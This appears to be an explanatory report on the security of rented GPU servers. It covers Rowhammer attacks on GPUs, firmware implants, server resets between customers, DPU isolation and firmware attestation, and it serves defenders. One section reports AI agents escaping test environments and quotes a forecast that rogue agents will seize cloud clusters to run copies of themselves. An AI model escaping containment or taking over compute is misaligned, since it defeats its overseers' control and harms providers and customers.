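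The main research on shared GPUs concerns Rowhammer, an attack on memory. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed rows. Reading one row rapidly makes charge leak in nearby rows until some of their bits flip, so a program can change data it has no permission to access. Researchers have used this attack on ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attack to GPUs. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, found eight flips on an RTX A6000 workstation card after attacking four banks of its memory for 30 hours each. One well-placed flip was enough to ruin a model. The image classifiers in the test stored each weight as a 16-bit number, whose size depends on a five-bit exponent *e*:

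size of weight = 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + fraction)

Flipping the top bit of a weight's exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. After such a flip, one classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02%.

That experiment used trained models on a shared GPU with error correction switched off. The effect on a training run could differ, because each step adjusts the weights again, and such a large change might make the run fail visibly rather than corrupt it unnoticed.

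Three attacks in 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory. A program that changes its own entries can gain access to all of the GPU's memory and then to the server's. Researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech developed GDDRHammer (Sims, *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*). Another attack, GeForge, produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000 (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). Both attacks could take over the server only if the IOMMU was off.

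In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained root on the server with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver trusts. They also showed that one user could steal a language model's weights and another program's cryptographic keys from a shared GPU. Finally, they cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single branch in NVIDIA's maths library in GPU memory. This left the model's weights unchanged, so a customer who checked only the weights would not have detected the attack.

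An attack that lets an ordinary account gain root access matters most on a managed cluster, where the customer may not be meant to have root. A bare-metal customer already has root, but could still be harmed if a malicious package in its training software used the attack to gain it.

### How far error correction helps

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, which stores extra bits beside the data to repair errors. On the workstation cards, ECC can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. ECC slows the card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards.

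*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame ECC by concentrating the rapid reads on the rows beside its target. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The flips included 387 pairs and two triples within single blocks, more than ECC can correct in one block.

The researchers then turned ECC on for their own A6000 and caused roughly one fatal error an hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, a typical repair time for cloud GPUs, the server is down for about 5.5 hours a day. They also gained root access to the server after four days of preparation and less than two minutes of final work. A triple bit flip made this possible even with the IOMMU on, but double flips worked only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU shuts the program down about ten milliseconds after detecting the error.

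The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three cards were rented, and the cloud provider gave the researchers no option to enable ECC.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips, all GDDR6 | Tested without bit flips | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
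| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | A100 (HBM2e); laptop RTX 3080 (GDDR6) | Ruined a model's accuracy, ECC off |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 | Control of the server, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | None reported | Root on the server, ECC off and IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A30 (HBM2); RTX 4090 (GDDR6X); A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080 and RTX Ada workstation cards (GDDR6) | Root on the server with ECC on (A6000 only) |

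The table lists only some of the GDDR6 cards at risk. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with this memory and found most vulnerable.

### Are data centre training GPUs affected?

Large training clusters mostly use GPUs with HBM, memory stacked in layers beside the processor, and none of these attacks has produced a bit flip in HBM. However, the A100 is the only mainstream training GPU in the table, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor covered the H100 or anything newer. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's earlier notice on Rowhammer suggests that GPUs from the Ampere generation through Blackwell may be affected.

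The GPUThor paper argues that the A100's error correction, which is of the same strength, would miss the same triple flips. But nobody has shown how to cause those flips in HBM, so press reports that GPUThor's root access "can still work" on the A100 need a qualification.

NVIDIA's August 2026 notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, and data centre products for customers who need more assurance, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that shares computing among researchers. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. Sims notes that when GDDRHammer appeared, nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. The GPUThor researchers plan to release their code on 15 November 2026, which will make the attack easier for others to try.

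### Malicious GPU firmware

Rowhammer changes data in memory but not the GPU's firmware. Altered firmware would give an attacker steadier access because it runs on the processor that manages the GPU's work and memory. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes earlier research, called MOLE, that altered the firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs. The GPU did not check the firmware's signature, so an attacker who already controlled the operating system could load a malicious version. That version could then copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes a second and change the results of AI models while everything appeared normal.

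Copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, would take about an hour at that speed. But Mali GPUs mainly go into phones and other small devices. A bare-metal customer can also replace the firmware file that comes with NVIDIA's driver, but NVIDIA signs the firmware and its recent GPUs check the signature. So MOLE does not show that anyone can run altered firmware on an H100. An attacker would need a flaw in NVIDIA's check or access to its signing key to do that.

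### The forecast that AI agents will seize clusters

"Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity," Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote on X in 2026, in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable. He predicted that the next AI agents to go rogue successfully would "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

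Some of its premises have support. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking exercise in July 2026 and that another model, Kimi K3, broke out of its test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August. Neither escape needed a hardware flaw. The open BMC networks that Nanos and colleagues found are also consistent with Sutskever's view of provider security. But running a stolen cluster for long enough to matter is much harder than escaping a test, because the provider would probably notice that its customers had lost their GPUs.

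An agent seeking computing power would probably begin with stolen logins or a flaw in the software that schedules jobs, since either could give it access to many servers at once. Firmware would matter when the provider tried to take the machines back. Eclypsium warns that an attacker who spread from one BMC across a management network could make thousands of servers restart endlessly, and that staff could stop this only by going to the machines in person.

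## What happens to a server between two customers?

When a customer leaves, the provider resets the server and rents it to someone else, which the industry calls reprovisioning. Firmware survives an operating-system reinstall, so the provider has to reset it separately, and the next customer can rarely see whether the provider has done so. This also matters to customers on long contracts, because a provider may replace a failed server with a spare that another company recently used.

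### The Cloudborne experiment

In its Cloudborne research, published in February 2019, Eclypsium tested how IBM reset its servers. The researchers rented a bare-metal server from SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM had bought in 2013. They already knew that some of SoftLayer's Supermicro servers had vulnerable BMCs. They chose a data centre with only a few servers of one type, which gave them a good chance of getting the same machine back.

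The researchers noted the server's serial numbers and confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware, version 3.72. They then copied the firmware, changed one bit in a text file's comment as a harmless marker, and wrote the altered copy back to the BMC. They also added a BMC user account with administrator rights. None of this took hacking skills, because the server's operating system can send commands to the BMC over an internal channel that has no login. The only barrier is the BMC's check of the firmware's signature, and this BMC accepted the altered copy.

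The researchers returned the server and rented others from a different account until they got the same one again. IBM's reset had removed the extra user account but not the altered firmware. The BMC's logs also remained, and a new customer could learn from them what the previous one had done. The BMC's root password was unchanged, so a former customer who had learned it could have tried it again later.

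Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM in September 2018. In October, IBM asked the researchers to submit it again through web forms. IBM (2019) published its response on 25 February, a day before Eclypsium released the research. The company said it was now reinstalling factory firmware on every BMC before passing a server to another customer, even if the BMC already reported the latest version. It was also erasing the BMC's logs and generating new passwords. A process that updated only old versions would probably have skipped the researchers' server, because they had started with the latest version and changed only a comment.

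IBM rated the flaw low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server’s BMC component*, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. IBM had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and it argued that a BMC has too little processing power and memory to make such attacks easy. It also gave each customer a separate private network for its BMCs. Eclypsium replied that a BMC doesn't need much power to do harm, because it can access the server's files and memory and send data to an outside network.

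IBM's separate networks would help keep one customer from reaching another's BMC, but they would not protect against Cloudborne, because the altered firmware is already on the next customer's server when the rental begins.

Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access to a server in IBM's cloud on the morning of 26 February. This could be consistent with IBM's promise to rewrite the firmware on each BMC before renting out the server again, as IBM may not have reached that server yet.

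An Eclypsium executive told Data Center Knowledge that the same thing could happen at any cloud provider. That is plausible, but Eclypsium published a test of only one, IBM. The test showed that IBM's reset would have passed altered firmware to the next customer, but not that an attacker had ever used this or that an implant small enough to fit in the BMC could have stolen a customer's data.

### The steps of a sound reprovisioning

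A thorough reset covers every place where the previous customer could have left data or altered firmware. The table compares the steps of such a reset with SEC21, the wiping requirement in NVIDIA's rules for AI clouds. The wording of SEC21 is from NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* as of May 2026.

| Step | What it removes | What it can leave | Does SEC21 name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the drives | Training data, checkpoints and saved credentials | The drives' own firmware | Yes, for "all data drives" |
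| Clear the memory | Weights and data in GPU and main memory | Anything in flash memory | Yes |
| Reset the TPM | Keys the customer created in it | The TPM's firmware | Yes |
| Reset the BIOS | Changed settings, such as a disabled secure boot | Altered BIOS firmware, if the provider resets only the settings | Yes |
| Rewrite the BMC | Altered firmware | An implant that blocks the update; accounts and passwords, unless the provider resets them too | No |
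| Rewrite GPU, network card and drive firmware | Altered or outdated versions | Changes to the hardware itself | No |
| Reimage the DPU | An altered operating system on the card | The card's other firmware, unless the provider rewrites it too | No |
| Verify the result | Nothing, but it can expose a failed step | Parts that cannot supply reliable evidence | No |
| Admit the server to service | The old customer's network access | Anything the earlier steps missed | No |

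SEC21 requires providers to erase drives cryptographically. NVIDIA also requires self-encrypting drives, which use a key stored inside the drive to encrypt everything written to them. NVIDIA defines cryptographic erasure as irreversibly destroying all copies of the keys needed to decrypt the data. This can take seconds, while overwriting several terabytes can take hours. It also covers spare areas of the drive that the server cannot normally access. But the drive's firmware carries out the erasure and reports that it succeeded, and a bare-metal customer may have replaced that firmware.

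GPU memory and main memory lose their contents without power, so a full power cut clears them. An ordinary restart may not cut power to every component, so deliberately wiping the memory is safer than relying on a restart. Resetting the TPM deletes the previous customer's keys but should keep the identity that the manufacturer gave the chip, because the next customer needs it to verify that the TPM's attestations are genuine.

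"Resetting" the BIOS could mean restoring its default settings or rewriting its firmware. Restoring the settings turns protections such as secure boot and the IOMMU back on if they are on by default. It does not remove altered BIOS code, which could ignore those settings.

Rewriting the BMC's firmware is difficult because the provider often has to use the existing firmware to install its replacement. This is how the iLOBleed implant survived updates. A safer method is to write to the flash chip by a route that the BMC's firmware does not control, or to use a separate root-of-trust chip to check the firmware before the BMC starts. The provider should rewrite the firmware even when its version number looks correct, as IBM decided to do after Cloudborne.

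The provider can't rent out the server during this work. A full firmware update of a DGX H100 takes about 96 minutes, so the provider loses about 13 GPU-hours of rental. Automation reduces the staff time, but a provider with a waiting list still has a reason to skip firmware that appears to be up to date.

After the rewrite, the provider needs evidence that it worked. Cyber Security News (2026) advises providers to check GPU and BMC firmware against the manufacturers' reference values at every change of customer. The provider should quarantine a server that fails instead of returning it to the pool, and should connect a server to the new customer's network only after it passes.

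### The firmware that SEC21 leaves out

SEC21 mentions no firmware other than the BIOS, leaving out the firmware on the BMC, DPU, GPUs, network cards and drives. It does require a wipe of "any persistent or volatile memory", which could include the flash chips that hold firmware. But wiping those chips without rewriting them would leave the server unable to start, so NVIDIA probably means memory that holds customer data. It is also unclear whether "all data drives" includes the operating system drive or the small drive on the DPU.

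A provider could therefore comply fully with SEC21 and still leave altered firmware in the BMC, as IBM did in the Cloudborne experiment. CNP09, NVIDIA's separate requirement to return firmware to a known good state, covers most of this gap. A customer who copies NVIDIA's wording into its own contract should include both requirements and list the components.

SEC21 applies when the provider replaces hardware as well as when a customer leaves. This matters because a failed drive or GPU module may go back to its manufacturer for repair, and a replacement may come from another server.

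### Why the DPU needs its own reset

The DPU's Linux system runs on the card's own Arm processor cores, so it survives a reinstall of the server. Providers use it to run firewalls and to keep customers' networks apart.

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run a BlueField card. In DPU mode, the default for BlueField DPUs, the card's own operating system controls the network traffic. Zero-trust mode works the same way but restricts what the server's administrator can do to the card. In NIC mode, the default for BlueField SuperNICs, the card behaves like an ordinary network card.

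NVIDIA's default DPU mode treats the server's administrator as trustworthy, which makes sense for a company that owns its servers and employs the people who run them. On rented bare metal, the administrator is the customer. Nanos and colleagues point out that the default therefore trusts the party the provider is using the DPU to isolate.

A customer can reach the DPU through RShim, a driver that gives the server a private link to the card's Arm cores. An administrator can use it to restart those cores or install a new operating system on the card. NVIDIA documents this as a normal way to set up a DPU, so a customer wouldn't need to exploit a flaw. During the rental, the customer could try to change the firewall rules that separate it from other customers. The customer could also return the server with an altered operating system still on the card.

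If the provider then resets only the server, the altered DPU will handle the next customer's traffic. In NVIDIA's reference design, the DPU connects the server to storage and outside networks, so an attacker might be able to copy training data or checkpoints that the customer has not encrypted. The fast network between the GPUs normally uses other network cards.

An altered DPU could interfere with the reset. If a server boots through its DPU, as CoreWeave's do, the altered card could try to supply an altered operating system. Secure boot should reject an unsigned one, but the provider should still reimage the DPU through the card's own management port before relying on it to clean the rest of the server.

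Zero-trust mode blocks most of the ways a customer could access the card. It blocks RShim, restricts firmware changes from the server and stops the server from taking ownership of the card's network ports. It also blocks a diagnostic tracing tool and access to hardware counters. According to NVIDIA, the provider then manages the card through its Arm cores or BMC.

Some details determine how much protection a customer actually gets from this mode:

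- The provider can turn on each restriction separately, so a card described as "zero-trust" may still allow some changes.
- Most restrictions take effect immediately, but RShim stays open until someone cuts and restores the power, according to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that applies them.
- The tool works only on BlueField devices, so it cannot lock the ordinary ConnectX network cards in the same server.
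- By default, the server's administrator can switch a card between DPU and NIC modes from the command line, though NVIDIA lets the provider lock that option.

Zero-trust mode also doesn't undo earlier changes to the DPU. If a previous customer had access to the DPU in its default mode, the provider has to reimage it before locking it, or the locked system may be an altered one. Nanos and colleagues recommend both using zero-trust mode and installing a fresh image and firmware on the DPU at every change of customer. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN and Argus DPU*, a guide to building this kind of bare-metal cluster, includes a step for checking that zero-trust mode is active.

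The largest clouds depend more on hardware they design themselves. Amazon uses custom Nitro cards to isolate customers on its bare-metal servers, and Google uses its own Titan security chip as a root of trust, according to Eclypsium. Most neoclouds buy standard hardware, so they have to choose the right settings and apply them to every server.

### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 providers

Nanos and colleagues' tests of 32 clusters provide the broadest outside evidence on neoclouds' practices. They used the access an ordinary customer would have and looked only for publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old. They compared software and firmware versions with the minimum safe ones, checked how the provider had configured the cluster, and in some cases built a working attack. They also interviewed providers and their customers.

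| Finding | How widespread it was | What it means for another customer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reuses machines without setting them up afresh | A "common" design fault; one case in detail | Old software stays, and altered firmware may stay with it |
| Open BMC networks | No number published | Someone outside the provider may be able to reach the BMC |
| Outdated ConnectX firmware | One unnamed provider | Known flaws remain open |
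| Missing or incorrect InfiniBand keys | Two cases in detail | Other customers can see its servers on the network |
| Open RShim path to a DPU | At least one host, after checks at only a handful of providers | A previous customer may have altered the DPU |

According to the testers, providers tend to pass machines along instead of rebuilding them when they have no automated way to set up hardware, firmware and operating systems. In one case, several customers shared the control software for a Kubernetes cluster, and the provider was clearly sharing machines among them without a fresh set-up. Much of the software was more than two years old. The testers built an attack that let one customer run code in another's environment, and demonstrated it between two accounts they controlled. Because the customers were using the cluster at the same time, this is only indirect evidence of how the provider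 would have reset a returned server.

The provider with outdated ConnectX firmware also had old versions of three other programs. Microsoft's Azure passed the same four checks, but its NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum. Since part of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver, Azure was probably running old GPU firmware too. Old firmware suggests that the provider doesn't routinely install current firmware when it sets up a server, but it is not evidence of tampering.

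Many training clusters connect their GPUs with InfiniBand, a fast network that separates customers with partition keys. These keys determine which devices can communicate with each other. A management key stops an unauthorised server from changing a device's settings, and another key protects the network's central directory. One provider had given the testers a separate partition but left the default one active, and had not set the directory key correctly. A standard diagnostic command therefore listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider which keys to change.

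At a second provider, the testers could find 80 servers on the network but could not get their own four to communicate properly. The provider had not set a management key and had placed the testers' servers in both a private partition and the default one. It said the cluster was not ready for production and that it had rushed to deliver the machines. The provider also used a single key to log in as root on every server in the cluster, so anyone who stole it would have controlled all of them.

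Customers who aren't given root access may still be able to gain it. At several providers, the testers used a known flaw in NVIDIA's container software to break out of a container and become root on the virtual machine that hosted it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, which still separated them from the physical server. On a cluster that runs containers directly on the hardware, the same flaw could give a customer root on the server and a way to reach its firmware. Providers of managed bare-metal clusters therefore can't assume that only customers who were given root could have changed the firmware.

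### How the providers responded

Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and how to fix it, and gave each one 90 days before publication. By then, all had either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify it. The provider with the shared Kubernetes cluster took several months and repeated reminders, and fixed the problem mainly by upgrading the software and following its developer's advice. When providers were slow or hostile, the testers told those providers' customers and investors.

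One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about endpoints visible on the provider's network, saying that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the test date to November 2025. The sentence may have been about the 532 hostnames. If so, that finding predates the main round of tests, which began in April 2026.

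The article has little information on whether the fixes will last. Only a few of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and most patched monthly or less often. A provider can also correct a DPU's settings on one test server without changing the process that sets up the rest.

### Limits of the tests and the ClusterMAX ratings

The providers knew the clusters were for a review. They may have prepared them with extra care or, as the second InfiniBand case suggests, handed them over before they were ready, so it is hard to know how well the results represent what a paying customer receives. SemiAnalysis sells research on this market and benefits from striking findings, but its specific technical details and the providers' fixes make those findings more credible.

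The article does not name most of the providers with security failures or give a failure rate for firmware. It also does not report repeating the Cloudborne experiment, which involves changing a server's firmware, returning the server and renting it again, so it cannot show how many neoclouds rewrite firmware between customers. The clearest public test of that step is still Eclypsium's 2019 work on IBM's servers, done before most neoclouds rented out GPUs.

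SemiAnalysis published fuller ratings on 23 September 2026 in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which reviewed 77 providers and tracked 323. Only 19 earned one of the four medals, which run from Bronze to Platinum, and only CoreWeave and Nebius earned Platinum. Another 15 went into a new tier for providers that do the bare minimum. The team had extensively tested clusters from only 25 providers, so about two-thirds of the reviews probably relied on lighter tests, documents and interviews.

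ClusterMAX ratings combine ten criteria, including security, reliability, price and availability, according to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*. They also compare providers with one another rather than with a fixed standard. Customers therefore cannot tell from a high rating whether a provider rewrites the firmware on its BMCs. The ClusterMAX 3.0 results summary gives no figures on firmware resets. The ratings cover only managed clusters and omit unmanaged bare metal, where customers have the most freedom to change the firmware.

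## How does attestation show what firmware a machine is running?

Attestation gives a customer signed measurements of a machine's firmware, which are better evidence than the version number the firmware itself reports. Many parts of a current GPU server can produce this evidence, but customers can't always request it. The biggest gap is for customers who rent bare-metal H100 servers.

### The steps of a check

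The program that checks the evidence is the verifier. It can run on the customer's own computer or as a service of the manufacturer or another company. A check has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, or nonce. NVIDIA's GPUs expect one of 32 bytes.
2. The device's root of trust signs the nonce and the measurements with a private key that never leaves the device.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then follows a chain of certificates from the device's key up to the manufacturer's. It also asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them.
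4. The verifier compares the measurements with their reference values.
5. The verifier or the customer applies a policy to decide whether to accept the device.

If the nonce is *N* and the measurements are *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the device returns the measurements with this signature:

signature = sign(device key, *N*, *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ)

The fourth step requires each measurement *m*ᵢ to equal its reference value *r*ᵢ, and skips any measurement that has no reference value.

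Revocation matters because an attacker who extracts a device's private key can sign false measurements. In Intel's (2026) example for NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, the GPU's certificates don't expire until the year 9999, so NVIDIA would have to revoke them to withdraw a stolen key. The revocation check needs its own nonce, or an attacker could replay an answer from before the theft.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists each check as a separate result, so a customer can see which one failed. The list also shows whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging features are off.

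The policy has to deal with old firmware because the verifier looks up reference values for the version the device is running, so an old version with a known flaw will still match. The customer can set a minimum version to reject such firmware. NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate behind an old version's reference values, in which case its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch versions. If NVIDIA only places the certificate on hold, the verifier gives a warning, and the customer must decide whether to accept it.

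### The TPM's record of start-up

The TPM's start-up registers, called platform configuration registers (PCRs), hold the running hashes from measured boot. Each covers a different part of start-up. PCR 0 covers the motherboard firmware's code, PCR 4 the boot loader, and PCR 7 the secure boot settings. When the verifier asks about these three, the TPM returns a signed "quote":

quote = sign(TPM key, nonce ‖ SHA-256(PCR 0 ‖ PCR 4 ‖ PCR 7))

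SHA-256 is a hash function, and ‖ means joining strings of data end to end.

One register can combine many measurements, so an unexpected value doesn't show which of them changed. The server therefore keeps an event log that lists each measurement. The verifier recalculates the running hashes from the log and checks that the results match the register values in the quote. If an attacker has edited the log, they won't match. If they do match, the verifier can look through the log for the unexpected measurement.

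NVIDIA publishes reference values for each release of its own systems, but according to its *TPM Reference Measurements*, these values cover only the registers that stay the same across machines and configurations. For the other registers, the customer has to judge the log entries or record the values from a machine it already trusts.

A customer with root access to a bare-metal server can normally request a quote from the TPM without the provider's help. In a virtual machine, the TPM is usually the provider's own software, so the quote is only as trustworthy as the provider. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes such a software TPM, which covers the boot loader and kernel. On some of Google's confidential VMs (virtual machines designed to keep the provider out), the AMD or Intel processor can also sign a report on the hardware and firmware.

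### How GPUs, network cards and DPUs supply evidence

Devices with their own processors use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The requester and the device first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The requester then fetches the device's certificates and sends a GET_MEASUREMENTS command that includes the nonce. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight commands that its network devices support, including one that makes a device prove it holds its private key.

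SPDM gives each measurement its own index instead of combining them, so a verifier can locate a mismatch without an event log. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, describes NVIDIA's reference file for one version of ConnectX-7 firmware. Of the file's five values, the first appears to be a configuration version number, and the other four are hashes. For ConnectX-8 cards, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that one index covers a firmware component and another covers the server maker's configuration.

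The request also needs a route to the device. Andersen and Edery (2021) describe several in *Platform Security Overview*, a draft for the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs. In the strictest, a root of trust on the motherboard stops each device from starting until that device has supplied its measurements. The motherboard can instead collect the measurements after start-up.

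The BMC can also pass the nonce to the device and return the signed answer to an outside verifier. This suits a customer who doesn't trust the BMC, because a compromised BMC could block the answer but couldn't forge the device's signature. But the provider would have to offer this service, since it normally controls the BMC. NVIDIA's rules for AI clouds require firmware attestation during boot, but they don't require providers to let customers send their own nonce.

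### NVIDIA's services and the products they cover

An NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing has a root of trust inside the chip. The GPU's signed measurements cover the firmware in flash memory (the VBIOS), the firmware that the driver loads, and the fuses, which are switches that can be set only once.

NVIDIA runs three services for checking these measurements. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service publishes signed files of reference values for each firmware version. A second service reports which certificates NVIDIA has revoked. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) performs the whole check and returns a signed result.

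Customers can also verify the evidence themselves with NVIDIA's open-source tool, `nvattest`. They can collect it on the rented server and check it on their own computer, which is safer because malware on the server could fake a "pass" message. Local verification still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation status.

| Component | Form of attestation | Available outside confidential computing? |
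|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | TPM quote | Yes, normally to anyone with root on bare metal |
| A100 GPU | An early form of SPDM, for a proof of concept | No |
| H100 and H200 GPUs | SPDM, from a confidential VM | Probably not |
| B200 and other recent data centre GPUs | SPDM | Yes, with NVIDIA's current tools |
| NVSwitch in H100 servers | Through a confidential VM | NVIDIA documents no such route |
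| ConnectX-7, 8 and 9; BlueField-3 | SPDM | Yes, but the request may have to pass through the BMC |

In late 2024, a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum (*About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*) described attestation as effectively limited to Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. NVIDIA's tool now also offers "general GPU attestation" without confidential computing, but its instructions don't list the GPUs this covers.

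On systems without confidential computing, NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, attests only GPUs from the Blackwell generation or newer. It supports Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, but without attestation. A bare-metal customer with B200s (Blackwell) can therefore probably install the tools and check the GPUs itself, while a customer with H100s (Hopper) would probably have to give up bare metal and switch to a confidential VM.

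Even supported hardware can lack a reference value. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, from March 2025, a prospective buyer pointed out that NVIDIA's service had no file for one version of the H200's VBIOS. A verifier can still confirm that such a GPU is genuine, but it has nothing to compare the GPU's VBIOS measurements with.

### A single mismatch at index 9

Google Cloud lists a known fault in which GPU attestation fails because the measurement at index 9 doesn't match. Google Cloud and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Until then, customers can work around the fault by fully stopping the confidential VM and starting it again, but rebooting from within the VM's operating system doesn't help.

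Google doesn't give the results of the other checks. NVIDIA's verifier records them separately, so a GPU with no other fault would produce a report like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Nonce matches | True |
| Signature is valid | True |
| Certificates are valid and not revoked | True |
| Driver and VBIOS versions match the reference files | True |
| Measurements match | **Fail, at index 9** |

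The first four rows would show that a GPU with a genuine NVIDIA key had just signed the report, and that NVIDIA had published reference values for the versions in the report. The last row shows only that something covered by index 9 was different. A hash cannot show how large the difference is. NVIDIA's reference files also give the GPU's measurements generic numbered names, so the customer cannot look up what index 9 covers.

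A full restart clears the fault, so a harmless start-up problem is plausible, but a restart could also remove malicious code that existed only in the GPU's memory. Stopping the virtual machine may also move it to a different GPU, and a successful attestation there would not be evidence about the first GPU. The customer should therefore save the failed report and the GPU's identity before restarting.

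NVIDIA has documented another harmless cause of failed attestation. When some H100-generation GPUs develop a faulty memory channel, NVIDIA's repair process permanently disables the channel by setting a fuse. This changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so the GPU fails attestation even though its firmware is genuine and the repair worked. Updating the driver solves the problem.

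| Possible cause | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Altered firmware | The same GPU keeps failing with supported software, while others with the same versions pass |
| Development mode | The GPU passes after a restart in production mode |
| Unsupported driver or VBIOS | The GPU passes with a supported combination |
| Repaired memory | The GPU passes with driver 550.127.05 or later |
| Temporary start-up fault | The same GPU passes after a full restart |
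| Wrong reference value | Every GPU with that version fails at the same index |

None of these tests is conclusive. For example, an attacker who altered a whole batch of GPUs could make the failures look like the result of a wrong reference value. Updates can also cause a mismatch when two parts share a reference file. NVIDIA warns that a BMC and the programmable chip supplied in the same package must be updated together for their reference values to be valid.

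Staff might also start to dismiss attestation failures as false alarms if most of them are harmless. As a made-up example, suppose that one healthy GPU in 1,000 fails attestation and one GPU in a million has altered firmware. Even if attestation detects every altered GPU, only about one failure in 1,000 would be due to tampering. NVIDIA nevertheless advises that if a GPU still fails in production mode with supported versions, the customer should stop using the system and find one that passes.

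### What a passing result leaves unproved

Passing attestation shows that the measured firmware is what the manufacturer released, but that firmware can still have flaws. The MegaRAC vulnerability, for example, was in genuine BMC firmware, so a server with the unpatched version would have matched that version's reference values.

Attackers can also act after the measurement. A TPM's start-up registers record what the server loaded when it started, and a quote taken an hour later repeats those values with a new nonce. The GPUBreach attack changed NVIDIA's maths library in GPU memory without altering any firmware, so a firmware measurement would probably have stayed the same.

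Some parts of the server aren't measured or have no reference values. NVIDIA's service covers only NVIDIA's products, so a customer would need separate evidence for drives and power supplies made by other manufacturers. Coverage can also be incomplete within a single device. For the ConnectX-9, *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* marks which measurements NVIDIA's reference files include, and the customer has no published values to check the others against.

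The GPU's report also doesn't cover the driver on the server. When a developer loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, the GPU still passed attestation. A reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU, not the kernel module itself.

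A malicious driver could interfere with the customer's data before it reaches the GPU, so the customer needs separate evidence about the operating system, such as a TPM quote that covers the kernel and its modules. Google Cloud recommends secure boot so that the server loads only signed drivers. On bare metal, the customer normally installs the driver, so the main danger is an attacker who later gains root.

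Finally, a valid report doesn't prove which machine produced it, so the customer needs a way to tie the report to the machine running its work. An attacker who controls the connection could forward the customer's nonce to a clean server and return that server's signed answer. Recording each device's identity at the start of the rental would reveal a later substitution, but wouldn't help if the attacker had been forwarding requests from the beginning.

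### CENSUS's test on Google Cloud

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested one way to use attestation to show what firmware a machine is running. It used a confidential VM, protected by Intel TDX, on early-access Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and H100 GPUs.

A combined check of the processor and GPU didn't work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked two separate checks. The VM created a certificate for its network connections and put the certificate's hash, together with the customer's nonce, into a report signed through Intel's system. The customer checked this report, then opened a connection to the VM that used the same certificate. The VM ran the GPU check and sent the result over that connection. The customer therefore knew that the result came from the VM it had verified, but still had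 to trust the VM's software to query the right GPU.

The main checks worked as expected, but CENSUS could not verify every reference value independently. It rebuilt the Intel program that signs the reports from source code and got the same hash as Intel's version. It couldn't do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the VM, because Intel provided no way to reproduce it, or for Google's start-up firmware, because Google did not publish the source code. Customers had to trust Intel and Google for those values.

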